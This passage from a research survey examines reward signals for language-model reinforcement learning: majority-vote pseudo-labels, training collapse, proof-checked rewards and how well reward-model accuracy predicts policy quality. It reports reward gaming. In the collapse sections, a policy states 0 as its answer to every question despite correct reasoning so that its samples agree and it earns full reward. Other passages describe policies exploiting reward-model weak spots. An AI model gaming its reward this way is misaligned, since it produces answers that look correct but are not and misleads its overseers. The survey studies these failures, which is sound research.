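Whether wrong labels matter then depends on what they have in common. A hundred steps of equal length in random directions take a walker only about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction take the walker the full hundred. Wilson and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to updates. If the errors and the gold contributions have the same typical length, the sideways part of the update, as a fraction of the gold update, is

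√( ε × (1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_error) / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ_gold) )

where B is the number of prompts, ε is the share with a wrong majority, and each ρ is the average cosine between the contributions of two prompts. Suppose that 40% of majorities are wrong and ρ_gold is 0.02, close to what the researchers measured. If the errors are unrelated, the sideways part is 0.26 with 256 prompts and 0.09 with 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned as the gold contributions, it is 0.45 with 256 prompts and never falls below 0.4, however large the batch.

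The measured errors were almost unrelated to one another. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on prompts where the majority was right, the average cosine was 0.022 between gold contributions and 0.0004 between errors. The cosine between errors was about the same as for a random reward. The errors on these prompts are not exactly zero because the researchers determined the majority from a separate set of samples. On prompts where the majority was wrong, the average cosine was 0.0066 between gold contributions and 0.0002 between errors.

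Wilson and colleagues then tested the explanation by corrupting gold labels in two ways. In one, they flipped a fraction of the rewards at random. If they flip 20%, a right answer has an expected reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the average update gets shorter but keeps its direction. In the other, they flipped the same fraction by a rule that applied to every prompt, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. They ran both tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared several other rewards on the same answers:

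| Reward | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Reward model (GRM-Llama3.2-3B) | – | 0.982 |
| The answer of one randomly chosen sample | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Gold, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold, 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold, 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Length of the answer | – | −0.415 |

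With the same number of wrong rewards, the update kept its direction in one case and turned about 73 degrees away from the gold direction in the other. This matters for reward models because one that has learned to favour length or neat formatting makes the same kind of error on every prompt, and a larger batch doesn't average such errors away.

The reward model's shortfall was small, though. Its cosine of 0.982 is an angle of about 11 degrees, and the 95% interval, 0.974 to 0.991, slightly overlaps the interval for votes. The prompts were all math problems with short final answers, which suit voting, and the study didn't vary how familiar they were to the reward model. Wilson and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the reward model, so they didn't measure whether 11 degrees per step would add up to a large difference.

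### Twenty steps of training

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained twice from the same starting point, once with majority votes and once with gold labels, on the same prompts in the same order. After 20 steps, the vote-based update still had 98% of the gold update's useful component, and the angle between the two updates was 14 degrees.

The policy also improved on problems it hadn't trained on. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, 13 of those 66 (20%) had a correct one. By comparison, drawing new samples from the same policy corrected only 7% of wrong majorities. Three of the 68 majorities that were right before training became wrong.

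Gold labels nevertheless produced the better policy. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote on all of MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with gold training. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with vote training and 26.2 with gold training. Vote training therefore mostly taught the policy to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting, while gold training also made the votes more accurate.

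Errors in a single step can't easily explain this gap, and doubling the prompts per batch didn't close it. Part of the reason may be that errors from different steps weren't quite independent. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold updates and 0.001 for a random reward, and their sum grew slightly faster than the sum of unrelated errors would. The measurements cover only nine steps, but a small shared error has more time to build up in a longer run. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the following month, still says the field lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

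### Collapse

Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. On two of the sets, MATH and older AIME problems, the best accuracy matched that achieved with gold labels. On the harder set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

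As accuracy fell, the training reward and the KL divergence from the original policy suddenly rose. The researchers read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues give a clearer example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes as the reward. By step 846, the model answered 0 both to a question about a sucrose solution and to one about a moment of inertia. Its written reasoning contained the right answers, 68.4 g and τ₀/k, but the model put 0 in the answer box. All its samples gave the same answer, so it got the full reward.

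Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every prompt is the best possible strategy under this reward, because a policy that always answers 0 always agrees with itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single prompt, a vote reward drives the probability of the likeliest answer to 1, as with the unstable point at one half. That alone would give a different fixed answer to each question. The same answer can take over everywhere only if the error spreads between prompts.

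One plausible way for training to collapse starts with hard problems. Suppose a policy answers a hard problem 16 times. Three answers are zero and the other 13 are all different, so zero wins the vote. If the same thing happens on other hard problems in the batch, the errors all push the policy toward answering zero, and they add up as the length-based flips did. Zero becomes more likely on every prompt, so it wins more votes, eventually even on problems where the right answer used to win. Gold labels would reward zero only where it was correct. Once all the samples agree on every problem, the updates stop, so training can't undo the collapse.

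This account fits the earlier collapse on the harder dataset and may also explain why Wilson and colleagues saw no collapse. Performance in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps of 16 prompts each, or 6,400 to 9,600 prompts. Wilson and colleagues' 20 steps of 256 prompts used only 5,120, and the difference in the number of updates was even larger. Wilson and colleagues report that the randomness of their vote-trained policy's output rose sharply after step 15, but they didn't analyse that stage.

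He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on TTRL, describe the problem as more basic. Their paper, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argues that such rewards reinforce what a model already prefers, regardless of correctness, according to Wilson and colleagues' summary. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) This describes the end of a collapsed run well, but the gradient results show that it is incomplete, because training on some problems can improve answers to others.

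How soon a policy fails seems to depend on what it knew before this training. Rahman and colleagues found that votes led to lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths. But in *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with votes and raised its MATH-500 score from 44.4% to 48.4%. They used the MATH training set, while Rahman and colleagues used a different dataset and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy. Either difference could explain the conflict.

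Rahman and colleagues also made vote training work for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, where it had otherwise failed, by first training the model on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Training on the final solutions alone didn't help. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked solutions made the gains considerably larger.

### Keeping the vote from taking over

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to prevent a collapse. The simplest was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and a sample of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with gold labels, was enough to find that step.

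Another was to have the original policy vote once on every problem and keep those labels fixed. Training was then stable and about as effective, because the policy could no longer change the target by agreeing with itself. However, fixed labels can make the update less useful. At step 20 of their vote-trained run, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current policy's majority answers with the original policy's. The two sets of labels were almost equally accurate (right on 35% and 33% of prompts), but the older labels produced only 63% of the useful component of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current ones.

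Another option was to train only on the one-third of problems with the highest vote shares. This delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data, and accuracy reached about the level of training on the full set with gold labels. Like ScPO's vote threshold, this removes the hard problems on which a few matching wrong answers can win the vote.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the harder problems but penalises overconfident answers and problems with little agreement. Wilson and colleagues calculate from the published scores that, in two settings, the method gives 81% and 97% of the gain from gold labels.

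### Proofs as a check on the vote

A vote can also propose an answer without deciding whether it is accepted. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to keep a popular wrong answer from being accepted. JURY-RL does this with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

For each problem, the policy writes eight answers, and the most common one becomes the candidate. Software translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every answer that matches the candidate gets a reward of 1. Checking only one answer per problem reduces the amount of computation needed.

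A failed search doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, since the software may have mistranslated the problem or missed a proof. Chen and colleagues therefore use a fallback reward based on the other answers. If a fraction α of the eight answers match the candidate, the fallback is

candidate's answers: −cα + cα²

other answers: α × (support − average support) + cα²

where c is 0.01 and an answer's support is the fraction of the remaining non-candidate answers that agree with it. Suppose four of the eight answers match the candidate, two share a second answer B, and the last two are C and D. Each B has a support of 1/3, and C and D have none. B's answers get a reward of about +0.086, C and D get −0.081, and the candidate's answers get −0.003. The fallback thus favours the runner-up, and agreement still counts for something when there is no proof.

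Chen and colleagues trained three policies on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks of maths, code, instruction following and general knowledge:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Gold labels | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proofs, with no reward when the search fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
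| Proofs, with votes when the search fails | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL performed about as well as training on gold labels. For the largest policy, most of its advantage over training on majority votes came from the proofs, while the fallback mattered more for the two smaller policies.

By the paper's formula, the reward in the fifth row is the same as an ordinary majority vote, because a matching answer gets 1 with or without a proof. Yet the scores differ by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues take this row as evidence that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up a collapse. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, though, the gap shows how much two vote-trained runs can vary, perhaps because one collapsed earlier. Differences of 1 or 2 points elsewhere in the table may then not mean much.

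A proof doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Of the candidates that the Lean system accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model judge. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If the translation software consistently mistranslates one type of problem, it will produce the harmful kind of error, which is shared across prompts.

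### Higher scores without an informative reward

All these studies judge a reward partly by whether the policy's score went up, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed that this isn't enough. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved a model as much as gold labels did, and techniques that worked on one family of models often failed on another. Qwen models in particular improved with rewards unrelated to correctness.

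A random reward favours no answer on average, so its expected update is zero. Any gain must come from something else in the training or from what the model already knew. One proposed explanation is contamination, meaning the test questions and their answers were in the model's original training text. If so, almost any training that makes the model more likely to recall those answers will raise the score, even if the reward doesn't depend on which answers are right.

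Learning the expected format may also explain some of the gains. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those in the middle level, which is strange if the score measures mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2% of these problems. Some of this gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer clearly. The reported starting points also vary a lot between papers. *TTRL* reports 60.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, *From the Inside Out* reports 59.1% and *JURY-RL* reports 49.2%, so the same final score would look like a much larger gain in some papers than in others.

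The obvious control is a run with random rewards and everything else unchanged. Votes are informative only to the extent that training on them beats this run. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, rewarding a randomly chosen candidate when no proof was found. This lowered the averages by 3 to 6 points compared with giving no reward, so the choice of reward mattered, at least in their setting.

Questions written after a model's release also help control for contamination. Qwen2.5-7B came out in September 2024, after AIME 2024 but before AIME 2025. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, vote training raised its score from 4.4% to 11.3% on AIME 2024 (6.9 points) and from 1.7% to 4.2% on AIME 2025 (2.5 points). Training on gold labels added 14.0 and 9.6 points. The smaller gain from vote training on AIME 2025 is weak evidence of contamination, because each set has only 30 problems and the newer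 one seems harder for this model. But it is the only vote-training gain here that contamination could hardly have inflated, and it amounts to less than one problem.

Wilson and colleagues checked MATH-500 for overlap with their reinforcement-learning data and found one identical problem and 22 close matches among its 500 problems. The check didn't cover the much larger pretraining data. Overlap is less of a concern for their comparison of updates, because it measures whether votes and gold labels push the policy in the same direction, and a random reward gave a cosine near zero.

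Training on majority votes can also help models outside the Qwen family, though the improvement is much smaller than the headline Qwen results suggest. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score rose by 2.9 points when trained on votes and 3.5 when trained on gold labels.

### Evidence closer to logic puzzles

The training runs above mostly used mathematics or science. The closest experiment to logic puzzles is by Rahman and colleagues, who trained on graph tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated problems. One test task, Largest Island, is to find the largest connected area in a grid. The researchers replaced some gold labels with the policy's most frequent wrong answer, which is the label that majority voting would produce when the majority is wrong.

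On maths and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. On the graph tasks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got worse once half the labels were wrong. The smaller models could not be included because they solved none of the graph problems in 16 attempts. Models that tolerate wrong majority votes in mathematics may therefore not tolerate them on puzzles, where they have had less relevant practice.

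A vote on full ZebraLogic grids would have different weaknesses on large and small puzzles. On large puzzles, all 16 grids may differ, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first answer, as Wilson and colleagues' does, would then reward an arbitrary grid. Such errors are mostly unrelated and should cancel out. On small puzzles, matching errors are more likely. The clues come from a few templates, so a policy that reads "directly to the left of" backwards would make the same mistake on many puzzles, and those errors would add up.

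Developers don't need a vote for these puzzles, though, because once software has translated the clues correctly, it can check any proposed grid against them without knowing the solution.

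## Does better ordering produce a better model?

Most of the results so far measure how often a signal puts the better of two answers first, but developers want a better policy. The direct way to check whether better ordering produces one is to train a policy with each of several reward models, keep everything else the same, and compare the policies. This is expensive, so few researchers have done it. Their experiments suggest that a reward model with very poor ordering ruins a policy, but that among reasonably accurate reward models, accuracy only weakly predicts which one will train the best policy.

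### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran an early experiment of this kind to build their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of preference pairs. The chosen answer was the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer came from a random rank, which was the same for all nine models.

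Frick and colleagues trained one policy on each set of pairs with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table shows each trained policy's Arena score relative to the original policy's score of 1178. The 95% interval for every score is about ±10 points.

| Reward model that picked the pairs | Change in Arena score |
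|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM | +11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, did not improve the policy. The best one added 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against the original policy. InternLM2-20B-Reward was slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter version at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (63% against 60%), but it trained a clearly worse policy.

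Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that scored well on RewardBench. The scores therefore covered a narrow range, and small differences within it may have reflected tuning to the test.

The best predictor of the final scores was accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Arena users had voted on, and the benchmark's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with those scores. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the scores better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak.

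These correlations are less certain than they look. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before naming the best. The test was also unusually similar to its target, since Chatbot Arena supplied the test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes. DPO used a fixed set of answers, so the reward models never had to score answers from a policy that had changed.

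### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning disagree

Malik and colleagues directly compared the two main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers to each question from seven tests of maths, code, factual recall and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87. The maths part of the benchmark predicted results in maths and coding especially well. All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models fewer wrong answers to rule out.

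For reinforcement learning, they trained the same model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their numbers are comparable only within each column.

| Base of the reward model | Training preferences | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
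| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score ranked first of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it raised the policy's average score by only 0.4 points, from 54.1. PPO with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the average by 6.1 points.

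Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage. The policy and the most useful reward models all came from the Tulu series. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 descend from the same base model, but even the difference between them was enough to remove most of the benefit. The prompts also mattered. Reward models trained only on Skywork's preferences did worse in PPO, which used Tulu's prompts.

Nine reward models matched the policy in both respects. Their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the two is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine cases, so above a certain level, more accuracy made no visible difference.

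The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models probably didn't just misjudge Tulu's answers, because they were the best at choosing among them in best-of-16. The problem probably arose either as the policy changed or from something that doesn't affect best-of-N, such as the size of the gaps between scores.

### The same order with a weaker signal

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* how the size of the gaps between scores can matter. Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time. One reward scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rewards put the answers in the right order, so both have a ranking accuracy of 100%, and best-of-N keeps the same answer with either.

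In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) in proportion to

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

| Answer | Narrow reward | Push | Wide reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | −0.0033 | 0 | −0.167 |
| Middle | 0.51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.52 | +0.0033 | 1 | +0.167 |

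At the same learning rate, the policy starts to improve 50 times more slowly with the narrow reward. Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean reward over the answers the policy tends to write. Here it is 0.000067 for the narrow reward and 0.167 for the wide one. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

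variance^(−1/3)

so a variance 2,500 times smaller makes this minimum time about 14 times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than one that orders almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate one gives a good answer a much higher score than everything else.

The usual KL penalty can make the difference permanent. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. DPO is derived from this formula. With β = 0.1, the narrow reward would raise the best answer's probability from 33% to only 37%, while the wide reward would raise it to 99%.

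In this example a developer could fix the problem by multiplying the narrow scores by 50. This is harder when a reward model has wide gaps on some prompts and narrow gaps on others, because multiplying every score also enlarges the wide gaps. GRPO avoids this by rescaling the scores within each group of answers, but then a gap of 0.01 that is only noise counts as much as a real gap of 0.5.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made one more reward by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. Before the test, they put all the rewards on a common scale.

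| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even the true reward improved it more slowly than one of the learned rewards did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward with a very small variance. An average of variance and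 accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The advantage of the inaccurate rewards was temporary. In longer runs, policies trained with learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and some could get worse. Variance without accuracy does not help either. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the largest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

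The training data also affected which answers the reward models ordered accurately. The model trained on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate of the learned rewards on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's own answers.

A majority-vote reward is 1 for answers that match the majority and 0 for the rest, so the gap between rewards stays wide as long as the answers differ. If a share v of the answers match, the reward's variance is v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half of them match. This variance speeds up training just as much towards a wrong majority as towards a right one.

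### Which errors do harm?

Ranking accuracy counts every reversed pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Princeton group, argues that some errors in a reward harm training, some make no difference and some help. The analysis covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and uses exact average updates instead of estimating them from samples.

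The formula for the push explains why both kinds of error are benign. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability, so scoring it far too low instead of slightly too low makes little difference. An answer the policy almost never writes gets almost no push, so a wrong score for it has little effect, at least for a limited period of training. But in best-of-N, one rare, badly overrated answer can decide the result.

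The best-known harmful error a reward model can make is to score a bad answer above the best one, which leads the policy towards the bad answer. A less obvious one is to give a bad answer a middling score, because the policy can get stuck on that answer if it writes it much more often than the best one.

For the same reason, it can help to underrate an answer that really is mediocre. The numbers in this example come from one of the paper's simulations:

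| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Altered reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad answers | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer gets eight times as much push as the best one because it is ten times as common. It gains probability so quickly that the best answer's probability falls at first. The policy then writes mostly mediocre answers and takes a long time to switch to the best one. With the altered reward, the best answer gains probability from the start, even though this reward is less accurate. It ties the mediocre answer with the three bad ones, so it correctly orders only four of the seven pairs of answers that differ in true quality.

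Rewarding only the best answer works only if the policy sometimes writes that answer. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. With half a point for each constraint, the policy could learn only the easier one. When they gave a point only for satisfying both, the policy learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Rewarding each correct cell in a logic puzzle might cause a similar problem, although they didn't test this.

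### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues used the classification to design a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It is the share of test items for which

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the chosen answer, V)

where V is the reward model's average score for ten answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If V is 0.7, harm-aware accuracy does not, because both answers are below the policy's average and training would push the policy away from both. If V is 0.3, both measures count an error.

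They then trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, on prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. These are the accuracies of four of the reward models and the average improvement in true reward for each policy:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
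| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

OffsetBias-RM-8B was the most accurate of the 13 reward models, and RM-Gemma-2B was the least. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked sixth in accuracy. Training with it made two of the policies much worse, but it was the best of the 13 for OLMo, so no measure that ignores the policy could have predicted both results.

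Calculated from the paper's results, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and improvement was 0.34 for Qwen, 0.14 for the larger Llama model, −0.11 for the smaller one and −0.21 for OLMo. Harm-aware accuracy raised the two Llama figures to about 0.3 and just under 0.4 but made little difference to the others. It could hardly have changed the Qwen figure, because Qwen's policy was an untuned base model whose answers scored so low that V almost never exceeded the score of a rejected answer, which made the two measures nearly identical. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance.

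Harm-aware accuracy looks more useful for choosing a single reward model. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of the best available improvement for the larger Llama model, 18% for the smaller one, 16% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen. Picking by harm-aware accuracy would have lost none of it for either Llama model, 22% for OLMo and 3% for Qwen.

Another weakness of the experiment is that it used a reward model in place of human judgement. ArmoRM defined both the correct order of the test pairs and the quality of the trained policies, so a policy that learned to exploit ArmoRM's mistakes would appear to have improved. Shang and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the study with a different reward model as the standard, and with a GPT model comparing answers from before and after training. The overall pattern was similar. For the larger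 Llama model, the GPT model chose the new answers 77% of the time after training with RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate reward model, and 65% of the time with OffsetBias-RM-8B, the most accurate. Those were the highest and lowest of the 13 win rates, though each comes from a single training run.

### Tests closer to the training prompts

When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts, its correlation with improvement became negative. Accuracy seems to predict improvement much better when the test resembles the training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a similar contrast for 17 reward models used in GRPO. Accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge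 explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of individual users' preferences predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

Checking a judge's reasons may help too. In *R-Align* (2026), generative judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also checked the judges' reasoning had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, so they differed too little to predict policy quality well.

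In each of these papers, the researchers found that their own measure predicted best. Malik and colleagues provide a rare outside check by comparing their PPO results with Preference Proxy Evaluations as well as with their own benchmark. On the human-preference pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the Llama-based reward models scored at least as well as the Tulu-based ones but trained worse policies. Accuracy on those pairs, which had been the best predictor for Frick and colleagues, did not predict results with a different policy and training method.

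### How poor is too poor?

All these weak correlations come from reward models that were at least fairly accurate. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped labels, and the worst of these lowered the policy's average by 16 points.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a similar lower limit in a more realistic setting. *PrivacyAlign* studies AI agents that write messages for a user and may reveal private details from emails or calendars. People compared 1,350 pairs of messages, marking whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required. The researchers tested three small language models as judges on 200 held-out pairs. Without training, the judges agreed with people on 43% to 52% of the pairs, which the researchers regard as near chance. Using such a judge as the reward made the policy worse.

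Training the judges on the human preferences and leak labels raised their accuracy to between 77% and 83%, and all three policies improved. The most accurate judge, built on Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, was used to train a policy from the same model. The share of that policy's messages that neither leaked nor left out anything important rose from 19.1% to 26.1%. Leaks fell from 56.1% to 27.8%, but omissions rose from 53.4% to 62.4%, so part of the improvement in privacy came from saying less.

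The judge's accuracy on the test pairs gave no warning of this. Annotators had marked only about one in six messages as leaving something out, so the researchers considered the omission labels too few to train on. The policy then moved towards the kind of error that its judge had learned least about. When Tamber and colleagues instead showed the untrained judge people's comments on two earlier responses to the same prompt, leaks fell almost as far, to 28.6%, omissions fell slightly, to 51.2%, and 32.6% of messages had neither fault. (Language models with access to the human comments produced all these percentages.)

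A reward model therefore needs reasonable accuracy to be useful in training, but accuracy alone isn't enough. Prasad and colleagues trained a better policy with votes on ZebraLogic. That result is stronger evidence for votes than the higher number of correct orderings, although other differences between the two methods also affected it. The table shows how far a gain in ordering accuracy supports each of four claims.

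| Claim | Support from a gain in ordering accuracy | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The signal orders these pairs better | Direct, if the labels are right and the gain is larger than chance variation | The number of ties and how the test counts them |
| It picks better answers in best-of-N | Fairly strong, if the pairs resemble the policy's own answers | A trial with the intended N, because rare overrated answers matter more as N grows |
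| It trains a better policy | Weak once accuracy is reasonable, though very low accuracy is a good reason to reject a signal | Training runs with the old and new signals from the same starting policy, and one with random rewards |
| It works better in a new domain | Very little | Labelled pairs from that domain, preferably written by the policy in question |

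## What developers report from their own training

Most of the experiments described so far trained a small policy on one kind of task. Developers train the models they release on many kinds of tasks, and some publish technical reports on how they did it. These reports are good evidence of what a team did and what went wrong, but weaker evidence of why, because a team trying to finish a model usually changes several things at once and rarely repeats a run.

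### Prompts the reward model had not met

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models in successive reinforcement learning stages. The first stage covered general helpfulness and used a scalar reward model, which the team built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Later stages covered following explicit instructions, maths, contest programming and software repair.

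When Wang and colleagues used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the first stage often became unstable or collapsed. They attribute this to misleading scores from the reward model, so they took the prompts for this stage from the preference pairs used to train it. The policy's answers to those prompts could still be unlike the answers in the pairs. The team doesn't report how many runs collapsed or which prompts were responsible, so their account is good evidence that unfamiliar prompts can ruin a serious training run, but not of how often this happens.

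The team also removed maths and contest-programming prompts, because rules and tests could score those more reliably later. In early experiments, leaving the maths prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems. Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. The reward model may have been unable to check a solution in one pass, which could also explain ArmoRM's poor results on logic puzzles. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause, because the reward model had already trained on the maths prompts if they came from the preference pairs like the rest.

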